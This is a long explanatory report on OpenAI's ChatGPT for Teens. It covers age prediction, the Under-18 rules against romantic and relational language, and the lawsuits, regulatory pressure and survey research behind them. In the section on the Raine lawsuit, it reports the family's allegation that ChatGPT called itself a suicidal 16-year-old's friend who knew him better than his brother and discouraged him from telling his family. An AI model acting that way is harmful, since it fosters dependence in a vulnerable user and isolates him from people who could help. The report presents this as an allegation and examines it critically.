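# How ChatGPT for Teens discourages emotional attachment and reminds teenagers that it is not human

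## What ChatGPT for Teens is and how an account is placed in it

ChatGPT for Teens is the version of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT that the company applies automatically to accounts whose users say they are 13 to 17 or appear to be under 18. OpenAI launched it on August 18, 2026. Some of its features help with schoolwork, and others keep harmful material away from young users. A smaller group is meant to discourage teenagers from treating the chatbot as a friend or romantic partner and to remind them that they are talking to a machine.

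Many teenagers already use ChatGPT. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute, cites the institute's own 2026 survey, which found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds have used AI chatbots. About 40% of the whole age group mentioned ChatGPT, far more than mentioned any other chatbot. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families.

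In this report, companionship use means using a chatbot for friendship, romance or emotional company rather than for information or tasks. A companion chatbot is one that a company builds or markets to act as a friend, partner or character, such as those on Character.AI or Replika, though legal definitions vary. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, so this report looks at companionship use of a product that most people open for other reasons. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional support to the point where it harms a person's wellbeing or displaces other people. OpenAI uses the phrase "emotional reliance" in its measurements. Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, intentions or consciousness to something that is not human. Relational framing is language that presents the chatbot and the user as being in a relationship, as when the chatbot calls itself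 a friend. Emotional dependence can occur without anthropomorphism, since a teenager may know that ChatGPT is software and still come to depend on it.

### The same model with added layers

The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for certain accounts. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* presents it as "the same capable ChatGPT" with extra tools and protections. It is not a separate app or model, although The Next Web called it a separate version of the chatbot in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. The same underlying model therefore has to respond one way to a 35-year-old and another way to a 15-year-old, depending on how OpenAI has categorised the account.

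Most of the additions have little to do with attachment. Study mode guides a student through a problem with questions and hints, and homework reminders steer teenagers towards it when they seem to want a finished assignment. Content limits reduce exposure to material on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sex. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

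ChatGPT for Teens addresses emotional attachment through rules on how the model talks, reminders to take breaks, and reminders that ChatGPT is an AI. In its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI summarised the rules as avoiding romantic language, doing nothing to foster emotional dependence, and never suggesting that the model is conscious or has feelings. It also promised "product cues that consistently identify ChatGPT as AI". These cues are not-human reminders, meaning any message or interface element that tells users they are talking to an AI. OpenAI's current help page more cautiously describes reminders that "may" encourage breaks and make clear that ChatGPT is an AI tool.

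During long use, ChatGPT shows break reminders, which suggest that the user stop for a while. Teenagers see them more often than adults do. The Next Web reported at the launch that the reminders for teenagers also say that the user is talking to an AI and can leave its messages unanswered for a while. Teenagers can also pick an accent colour and a voice. OpenAI says it kept these options simple so that the app feels personal without blurring the line between a tool and a human relationship.

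### How a written rule reaches the model

The rules on ChatGPT's manner come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the first version in 2024 and has revised it many times. The *Model Spec* (2025), in its October version, begins with an overview written mainly for human readers. Most of the rest is direct instructions to the model, with explanatory commentary in separate blocks.

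Each instruction carries a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. OpenAI calls this the chain of command. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's explanation of the document's design, illustrates it with two requests. The model should generally agree to give a user a mock-insulting "roast", because the request outranks a low-level default against abuse, but it should refuse to help with a bomb, because hard safety rules outrank any user. OpenAI lists the Under-18 Principles, the part of the Spec that applies to teenagers, alongside these hard rules. On paper, then, a teenager cannot get ChatGPT to speak in a forbidden way by asking, whereas an adult can change much of its tone and persona with a single instruction.

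A document does nothing to a model by itself. OpenAI has four main ways of giving it effect in a product like this one:

- **Training.** OpenAI adjusts the model so that answers in line with the Spec become more likely and other answers less so. The result is a tendency, which usually carries over to new conversations but not always.
- **System prompts.** These are instructions that the company places ahead of the conversation, normally out of the user's sight. They let one model follow different rules on different accounts.
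- **Classifiers.** A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, for instance romantic roleplay or signs of self-harm. Its output can trigger a block, a change in how the model responds, or an alert.
- **Interface features.** A pop-up that suggests a break is ordinary software. It can appear whatever the model happens to be writing at that moment.

The protections in these layers have to be judged differently. An engineer can check that a reminder appears when it should, but judging whether the model avoids sounding like a friend means finding out how often it succeeds, in which conversations and after how many messages. OpenAI deliberately leaves technical detail out of the Spec, which it calls "an interface, not an implementation", so readers cannot tell from the Under-18 Principles which layer is supposed to implement a given rule.

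OpenAI also acknowledges that the Spec is a target. Its staff usually write it to describe behaviour between the present and three months ahead. OpenAI says its released models fall short because training may lag behind a new rule, can accidentally teach contrary habits, and cannot cover every situation that arises among so many users. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Such gaps seem likely in long, personal, meandering conversations. A published rule against posing as a friend is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI intends, but very little evidence of how ChatGPT behaves.

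### From parental controls to an automatic default

OpenAI built the product over about eleven months, starting with parental controls, which it launched on September 29, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent sent an invitation, and once the teenager accepted, the linked account received content protections, including reduced sexual and romantic roleplay. Only the parent could turn these protections off, but the teenager could unlink the account, in which case OpenAI would notify the parent.

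These protections reached only families that set them up. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the Youth AI Safety Institute argued from experience with social media that parental controls fail most families, because people do not understand or adopt them. OpenAI later relied less on parents. In November 2025 it published a Teen Safety Blueprint, which described its general approach to young users, and on December 18 it published the Under-18 Principles. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out the four commitments behind the principles: to put teenagers' safety first even where it conflicts with other goals, to promote real-world support, to treat teenagers as teenagers, and to be transparent. The commitment to real-world support, which includes encouraging offline relationships, bears most directly on attachment. By then OpenAI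 was also applying content protections to anyone who gave an age under 18 at sign-up, whether or not a parent's account was linked.

On January 20, 2026, OpenAI began the wide rollout of age prediction, a system that uses account and usage signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. On July 16 it announced more frequent break reminders for teenagers. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), OpenAI said ChatGPT should remain a tool for learning and creativity and "not a substitute for real-world relationships". The launch of ChatGPT for Teens on August 18 grouped these measures under one name, along with a tightened version of the Under-18 Principles. OpenAI switched on the new features gradually and, according to The Next Web, expected to finish within two weeks.

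Over this period, protection went from an option that families had to choose to a default for every teenager OpenAI could identify. The 2025 safeguards for linked accounts restricted types of content, including romantic roleplay. The 2026 rules also govern how the model describes itself, even in harmless conversations about homework or a bad day at school.

### How an account enters and leaves the teen version

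Teenagers do not sign up for ChatGPT for Teens and cannot decline it. The process applies to personal accounts, free or paid, and starts with the age a user gives. Someone who states an age between 13 and 17 goes straight into the teen version. (ChatGPT is intended for people aged 13 and over.)

Stating an adult age does not guarantee the adult version, because OpenAI can also run age prediction on accounts whose owners have given a date of birth. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) names four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time, and the stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. The estimate can change as evidence accumulates, so an account may move to the teen version after months in the adult one.

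When the age-prediction system has too little information or its estimate is uncertain, OpenAI's policy is to apply the teen version. OpenAI announced this rule before it had a working system. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it conceded that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age, and promised adults a way to prove their age.

Teenagers who enter ChatGPT for Teens in the ordinary way may get a short introduction. The version the Youth AI Safety Institute recorded had five screens, one of which mentioned that ChatGPT may suggest a break. When an updated age prediction moves someone out of the adult version, they instead receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. This is useful for an adult who was misclassified, but a 16-year-old who signed up with a false birthday might benefit more from an explanation of the new limits.

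An adult who wants to leave the teen version selects "Verify age" in the account settings and completes a check with Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. If the check confirms that the person is at least 18, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account. In January, OpenAI said that wrongly placed users would "always" have this option. Its help page now says that availability varies by account, though anyone moved out of the adult version by an updated prediction can still verify at any time.

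Accounts also leave the teen version when their users turn 18. In *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, OpenAI describes a process, still rolling out, that gives users about a week's notice before the protections end. If the system wrongly identifies a teenager as 18, the teenager can verify their age to stay in the teen version, but a parent cannot do it for them. Former teen users can turn a setting called "Reduce sensitive content" back on, but OpenAI warns that it does not restore everything they had before.

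At the launch, Notebookcheck pointed out that OpenAI's help page, as updated on August 18, still described age prediction in the European Union as forthcoming. Where prediction was not yet running, nothing contradicted a teenager's claim to be an adult. The current page no longer includes that line and gives specific verification rules for Italy, which suggests that age prediction has since started there.

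### Missed teenagers and misplaced adults

Age prediction can mistake a teenager for an adult or an adult for a teenager. The first error is the serious one for protection against attachment, because the teenager then gets ordinary ChatGPT, with break reminders at the adult rate. None of the protections OpenAI designed specifically for teenagers apply, including the rules on romantic language and claims of feeling. The rest of the Model Spec still does.

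The best available figure for this error comes from a Wall Street Journal report of early 2026, relayed by The Decoder in *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. The same report put ChatGPT's underage users at about 100 million a week. If the rate held across all of them, about 12 million would be using the adult version each week. The system may have improved since, but The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not disclosed its accuracy when the teen version launched. Outside testers have also reported adult-registered accounts that never switched to the teen version.

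Defaulting to the teen version in cases of doubt covers only teenagers whose age the system can't estimate with confidence. Teenagers classified as adults with high confidence stay in the adult version unless they correct the mistake themselves, which means volunteering for a more restricted product. Those who use ChatGPT as a girlfriend or confidant have the least reason to do so. They may also be harder to identify. If schoolwork is one of the topics that mark an account as a teenager's, the system has less evidence about someone who talks only about loneliness. This last point is conjecture, and OpenAI has published nothing that would test it.

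An adult wrongly placed in ChatGPT for Teens gains some protection against attachment but loses access to romantic roleplay and other mature material. To regain access, they must show their face or an identity document to a company they did not choose. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* collected complaints from paying subscribers after the January rollout, including one from a user who threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, its September 2025 statement of principles, that asking adults for identification compromises their privacy, and defended this as a tradeoff for protecting minors.

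The two errors trade off against each other, because moving the age-estimation system's cut-off to catch more teenagers also places more adults in the teen version. Adults far outnumber teenagers on ChatGPT, so even a small error rate among adults misplaces many of them. If ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, 100 million of them minors, and the system misplaced 5% of the adults (an invented rate, for illustration), 45 million adults would be in the teen version. If the system also missed 12% of minors, the teen version would hold 88 million minors, and about one in three of its users would be an adult.

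OpenAI has not said where it sets the cut-off. Its stated policy favours catching teenagers, but each adult wrongly placed in the teen version may complain or cancel a subscription. OpenAI also loses advertising, since adults on the free and cheaper plans may see ads and teenagers currently see none, according to *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, its comparison of the adult and teen versions.

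## Why OpenAI treated companionship as a risk for teenagers

In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, worried that young people were letting ChatGPT make their decisions for them. Later that year the company warned against using a chatbot in place of a friend, and by August 2026 it wanted to stop teenagers from mistaking ChatGPT for something with feelings. Over the same months bereaved parents sued OpenAI, and federal and state officials demanded to know how it treated young users. The company's stated reasons and the pressure on it rest on different evidence.

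### From taking advice to taking comfort

In May 2025 Altman said, among other observations about how young people use ChatGPT, that they "don't really make life decisions without asking ChatGPT what they should do". Fortune (2025) reported the remark in an article on Gen Z, which includes many adults.

By July, Altman plainly disapproved of young people relying on ChatGPT this heavily. At a Federal Reserve conference on bank regulation, someone asked what kept him up at night. He answered, in part, that some young people say they can't decide anything without telling ChatGPT everything going on in their lives, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). He said OpenAI calls this "emotional over-reliance", described it as "a really common thing with young people", and said the company was studying what to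 do about it.

Altman offered this kind of over-reliance, which has little to do with friendship, as an early, everyday example of a larger danger, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems they don't fully understand. He said it would trouble him even if ChatGPT gave far better advice than any human therapist. He called it "really common" but gave no figures, so this is an impression. OpenAI had only recently begun to collect evidence. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the company had never studied its users' emotional attachment before a joint project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

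The Teen Safety Blueprint of November 2025 moved the concern from advice to companionship. In it, OpenAI aimed to keep ChatGPT from becoming a substitute for a therapist or a best friend. The fear is that a teenager who takes every problem to a chatbot may stop taking any to a person. When OpenAI repeated the point in July 2026, it also reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. That figure leaves room for a great deal of companionship use, since the same teenager can ask for help with homework and also for sympathy.

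OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* explains how emotional attachment might arise. ChatGPT learns patterns in human language and produces the words most likely to fit. The result can feel as if ChatGPT "gets" the person typing, which makes it easier to believe what it says and to rely on it too much. The guide says that AI can help a teenager think but "can't truly support you emotionally".

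With the August 2026 launch, OpenAI turned to how the model talks to teenagers. *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (Axios, 2026) reported that the new rules cover terms of endearment as well as romantic language, and that OpenAI meant them to reduce anthropomorphism and emotional dependence. Allison Mishkin, the company's head of child development, told the Associated Press that staff had listed "the hypothetical cues that a model could give" that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with it (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). The word "hypothetical" suggests that OpenAI chose the cues by reasoning about what might cause attachment, and Mishkin did not say that it had measured which ones do.

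OpenAI has a separate argument for letting teenagers use ChatGPT at all. In July 2026 it compared keeping them off AI until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off the internet, which would have left that generation unprepared. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, told Axios that without a safe space teenagers are "going to go to a less safe model experience". Her argument depends on how many would switch, and she offered no figure. It also limits how strict OpenAI can be, because a stricter rule doesn't help lonely teenagers if it makes ChatGPT so cold or tedious that they move to an app that will act as their girlfriend.

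### The estimate of 0.15%

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT".

OpenAI wrote a guide to healthy and worrying use, which it calls a taxonomy. Worrying use includes signs of an exclusive attachment to the model that harms a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Merely enjoying a conversation is not supposed to count. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then ran a detection system over real conversations and estimated the share that showed the signs. It did not publish the full guide or the system's error rates.

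ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% comes to about 1.2 million people a week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reached the same number and called such totals "disturbingly large".

The estimate is shaky, as OpenAI acknowledged. When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector flags many people who don't have it, and OpenAI said it tolerated some false alarms in order to catch enough real cases. As an invented example, suppose 800,000 of the 800 million users were truly attached in a worrying way. A detector that caught 80% of them would find 640,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would add about 560,000 more. The total would be 1.2 million, which matches the published share. But nearly half of those flagged would be false alarms, and the detector would miss 160,000 real cases. With different error rates, the true number could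 instead be above 1.2 million.

Judging by the share of messages, even people whom OpenAI would count as attached probably spend most of their time with ChatGPT on other things. If they wrote as many messages as the average user, about one in five of their messages showed signs of attachment, and the proportion was lower if they wrote more, as seems likely. A weekly figure misses anyone whose attachment shows in some other week, so the number affected over a year could be considerably larger.

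OpenAI did not break this estimate down by age, so it does not give a rate for teenagers. The Wall Street Journal later reported a figure of about 100 million underage users a week. If 100 million of the 800 million users were minors, the rate among them could be anywhere from zero, if no flagged user were a minor, to 1.2%, if every flagged user were. A rate of 1% among minors would fit the published total if the rate among adults was below 0.03%. Before the wide rollout of age prediction, OpenAI could have made only a rough breakdown by age.

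Most of OpenAI's October 2025 figures concern ChatGPT's replies. The company estimated that an update had cut replies that broke its guidance on emotional reliance by about 80% in real use, but it did not report whether users became less attached. It also published a sample answer to someone who prefers talking to AI over talking to people. In it, ChatGPT encourages human connection but also says, "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me", which seems to conflict with the August 2026 rule against implying feelings. In October 2025 OpenAI was trying to keep people connected to one another, but it did not yet treat a chatbot's polite expressions of gladness as part of the problem.

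### The developmental argument

OpenAI allows adults some of what it forbids teenagers, including romantic roleplay. It justifies the difference with developmental psychology, with support from the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States. The APA reviewed an early draft of the Under-18 Principles, and OpenAI quoted the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, when it published them. OpenAI has never set out the argument step by step, but most of the premises appear in its statements and the APA's.

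The argument starts from the claim that young people need other people to develop. Evans described human interactions as critical for social, psychological, behavioural "and even biological development". This is the strongest part of the argument, because psychologists had good grounds for it long before people used chatbots. Those grounds don't establish whether chatbot companionship is a risk for teenagers.

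OpenAI must also assume that ChatGPT replaces some of this contact. Evans said that children and adolescents might benefit from AI tools if human interaction balances them, but he did not say how often that balance fails. A teenager who talks to ChatGPT instead of calling friends loses some of that contact, while one who would otherwise be scrolling alone may lose nothing. Surveys and experiments on companionship use are far more relevant to this assumption than general developmental science.

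Ortutay writes that adults can also anthropomorphise AI and develop unhealthy relationships with it, but that teenagers may be particularly vulnerable because their brains are still developing. The APA wrote in a June 2025 health advisory that adolescents are also less likely than adults to question the accuracy and intent of what a bot tells them. If teenagers were no more easily drawn in than adults, either the same restrictions should apply to everyone, or the case for treating teenagers differently would have to rest only on how much more they have to lose.

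The last premise is that a chatbot's manner helps to cause the attachment, so removing endearments and claims to have feelings will weaken it. The APA's statement doesn't directly support this premise. A teenager might depend on ChatGPT because it answers at two in the morning, remembers last week's quarrel and will keep talking for as long as the teenager wants, and a rule against romantic language wouldn't change any of those things. The premise is plausible, but it is a prediction about a design and needs to be tested.

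Evans also said that adults should thoroughly supervise young people's experiences with AI and discuss them, which OpenAI's product does not require. ChatGPT for Teens switches on whether or not a parent knows the account exists, and Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Associated Press that the aim was to make it safe even without parental controls. That aim is sensible, given how many families never set up such controls. But the APA's advice supports protecting teenagers in general much more strongly than it supports a product designed to work without adult supervision.

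### What the Raine family alleges

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide at age 16 that April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the case as the first of its kind against the company.

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC say Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely and numb, and that his grandmother and his dog had died. They say ChatGPT responded with sympathy and open-ended questions, never directed him elsewhere in those conversations, and became his closest confidant within months. They count a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 and more than 300 by April.

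In one exchange the lawyers quote, ChatGPT used relational framing, presenting itself as a friend who knew Adam better than his brother did. Adam had said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, while it had seen everything. It ended, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." The lawyers also allege that it later discouraged him from letting his family see how much danger he was in.

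Adam's parents blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used. They say it stored intimate details in its memory, had human-like mannerisms, flattered users, prolonged conversations, and was always available. They allege that OpenAI knew these features would endanger minors and released the model anyway, because users' emotional reliance would help the company dominate the market. They are asking for damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors. This is the parents' account, and their lawyers chose which conversations to quote.

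OpenAI denies responsibility in the case brought by Adam Raine's family. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that the company told the court ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people in his life. According to LexisNexis, OpenAI also argued in the filing that the harm involved "misuse" or other improper use of ChatGPT. In a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI offered the family its sympathy and argued that the complaint quoted selected parts of chats that needed more context.

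The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and, in the same conversations, present itself as the friend who understands best. If Adam did reach out to others without success, that would suggest some isolation that ChatGPT did not create, but it would not excuse a reply that set him against his brother. Deciding how much the chatbot contributed would require the full transcripts and evidence about the rest of his life, and even then the answer might be uncertain. Whatever a court decides about causation, people writing rules for a chatbot can learn from the exchange about his brother. If the quotation is accurate, the model could give that reply to a 16-year-old, and no rule or filter stopped it.

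The Raine case has moved slowly. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including Raine, and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had approved the team of lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. Neither decision settled whether ChatGPT was defective or caused anyone's death.

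Most of the early lawsuits concern adults. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, found that two of the eight cases in the original request for coordination involved minors, Adam Raine and a 17-year-old. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy and litigation group, announced a third teenager's case, over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15. His family's lawyers say that months of philosophical conversation with ChatGPT persuaded a healthy boy that life was only suffering. The group accuses OpenAI of fostering dependency in this case too, but the harm it describes came largely through the ideas in the conversations, which a chatbot could have discussed without ever calling itself a friend.

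### The Character.AI cases

By the time the Raines sued, Character.AI had spent most of a year in court over the same kind of claim. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Families in other states brought similar cases involving minors. People ordinarily used Character.AI's product for companionship.

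An early ruling in the Florida case mattered to OpenAI because it meant other AI companies could no longer count on a free-speech defence to end such a case before a court examined the facts. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output. As Bloomberg Government reported, the judge rejected that argument and let most of the family's claims proceed. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, which left the question of liability undecided.

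### Regulators, senators and attorneys general

On September 11, 2025, two weeks after the Raine suit, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. The FTC was concerned that a chatbot can talk like a friend or confidant, and that children and teenagers may trust it and form a relationship with it. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Snap, to explain how they test for harm to young users, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell parents.

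The FTC was using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing. But it covered OpenAI, which makes a general-purpose assistant, alongside the maker of a companion chatbot, so OpenAI could hardly go on treating companionship as an issue only for other companies.

Five days later, Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on harm from chatbots. OpenAI published its principles on teenagers' safety and its plan for age prediction the same day. By early November, senators had introduced a bill that would ban chatbots for minors, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025), which also reported that OpenAI hoped lawmakers would use its Blueprint in drafting their own standards.

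Nine state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, sued OpenAI in 2026, Florida's in June and the other eight on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the October complaints. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and cite the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and builds dependency. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to one argument made in eight courts rather than eight independent investigations.

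### What the dates suggest about motive

OpenAI was worried about emotional reliance before anyone sued it over a teenager's death. Its study with MIT, Altman's July remarks and the August 2025 launch of GPT-5 all came before the Raine complaint. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* credits GPT-5 with progress in "avoiding unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

One week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced new safeguards for teenagers and people in crisis, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, counted three posts about teenagers in two weeks that September. Parental controls followed less than five weeks after the suit. Engineers may have been working on them earlier, but the announcements look like a response to the lawsuit and a hearing.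 OpenAI already recognised the problem, but pressure seems to have affected when it acted and how much it publicised what it did.

It is harder to tell how much pressure influenced the August 2026 rules. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’* linked the launch to growing legal scrutiny, which fairly describes the setting. Florida had sued two months before the launch. The other eight states sued eight weeks after it, so their complaints cannot have prompted it, though OpenAI may well have expected more suits. Some of the rules closely match concerns in the Raine complaint. A chatbot that follows them would not describe itself as a teenager's friend who has seen everything and is still listening. But an APA psychologist worried about displacement would want the same rule, so the resemblance cannot show whether OpenAI was responding to the complaint or to psychologists' concerns.

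OpenAI may have had financial reasons both for and against restricting companionship. The Raines' lawyers argue that attachment keeps people on the product. If so, break reminders and a cooler manner would reduce use. But the restrictions may also make up for that loss. Ortutay notes that a version tailored to studying could help OpenAI bring its product into schools. A chatbot that looks like a study tool is also easier to defend against a bill banning chatbots for minors, and a ban would lose the company far more users than break reminders would. OpenAI openly opposes keeping teenagers off AI, and it could sincerely hold that position while also profiting from it.

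Internal records might show who proposed the ban on implied feelings, what evidence that person had, and whether anyone at OpenAI objected because teenagers would use ChatGPT less. The lawsuits could make these records public, since plaintiffs can demand them before trial. OpenAI could also publish its estimate of emotional reliance among users under 18, with error rates, and show whether that reliance fell after August 2026.

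## Judging whether attachment to a chatbot harms teenagers

Outside researchers can test some of OpenAI's reasons for restricting how ChatGPT talks to teenagers. Surveys show that many teenagers use chatbots for company, though the surveys define company loosely. A large experiment on adults supports the idea that a chatbot's manner strengthens attachment. It is much less clear whether attachment leaves teenagers worse off, because the evidence about them is mostly correlational and the main experiments recruited adults.

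### How many teenagers use chatbots for company

Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. In a widely quoted result, 72% said they had used an AI companion. Common Sense Media also called 52% "regular" users, but this meant only that they used companions a few times a month or more, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. The regular users included 21% of teenagers who used companions a few times a week and 13% who used them daily. The daily users are the most relevant group for concerns about dependence.

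The survey also defined companions broadly. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) quotes the definition: "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Its examples included chatting about one's day, talking through feelings and role-playing with fictional characters. Character.AI and Replika counted, and so could ChatGPT if a teenager used it as a companion, but homework helpers did not. A 15-year-old who had once told ChatGPT about a quarrel could therefore truthfully report having used a companion. Michael Robb, who leads research at Common Sense Media, told Education Week (2025) that the figure was so high he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models behind them, though he still thought a lot of teenagers were using companions.

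More recent international surveys give lower numbers. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found a similar share of young people with AI companions in 11 countries, according to *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026). Most of those with a companion said it was easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

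The gap between 72% and a third probably comes more from differences in the questions and samples than from any fall in use. Common Sense Media offered a long list of examples and counted anyone who had ever tried one. Gallup's respondents were older on average and lived in countries where AI use varied widely. Almost 40% of young people in Brazil used AI daily, compared with 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain.

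These headline figures don't separate ChatGPT from companion apps, but a survey of 2,028 British adults does. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. If teenagers are at all similar, rules for ChatGPT reach far more of this behaviour than rules for companion apps do, although people who use companion apps may spend much longer on them.

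### Why the link with loneliness is hard to interpret

Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The chatbot may cause the loneliness, for instance by filling evenings that a teenager would otherwise have spent with friends. Or loneliness may lead teenagers to the chatbot. Something else could also cause both. A teenager who has just changed schools, for example, may be lonely and also have more free time to use a chatbot. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell from their findings which explanation was right.

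A single survey can make chatbots appear to cause loneliness when lonely teenagers are just more likely to use them. Suppose, in a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, that 200 are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others start using a chatbot companion that has no effect on them. Of the 300 users, 100 (33%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14%). The survey would find that users are more than twice as likely to be lonely.

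Now suppose that only 143 of the 1,000 are lonely at first, that 300 start using a chatbot regardless of how lonely they are, and that using it makes 57 more of them lonely. A survey taken afterwards would give the same percentages.

Surveying the same people repeatedly helps, because it shows which change came first. If teenagers who use a chatbot heavily in spring are lonelier by autumn than their earlier loneliness would predict, the explanation cannot be only that lonely teenagers use chatbots more. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's review of the research, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. Loneliness and chatbot use may increase each other, or an outside cause, such as a bad year, may have increased both. Repeated surveys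 don't rule out outside causes.

Some researchers measure the steps between chatbot use and loneliness. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* uses three rounds of surveys to test two opposing effects: the chatbot may comfort students directly, or its undemanding company may make them more anxious around people and so lonelier later. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* examines whether users think the chatbot has replaced time with others. That is worth asking, but users may not know how they would otherwise have spent the time.

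Researchers can also track people before and after they start using a chatbot and compare them with similar people who don't start. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applies this kind of quasi-experimental design to social media data. The reliability of the comparison depends on how similar the two groups are.

A randomised trial removes that problem by assigning participants to groups by chance, so that differences in earlier loneliness, family trouble and everything else tend to even out. But a trial tests only what the researchers assign, so a trial in which everyone uses a chatbot can't show the effect of using one.

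### Short relief, little lasting change

Brief experiments mostly favour chatbots. According to Moen, chatting briefly with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person. In an experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who sent the chatbot more messages reported a larger drop in loneliness. But 23% of the chatbot group left the experiment, against 14% of the control group. If the people who left were those who disliked the chatbot, it would look more comforting than it was. The researchers checked for this by comparing participants with similar demographics, which helps only if dislike of the chatbot is related to demographics.

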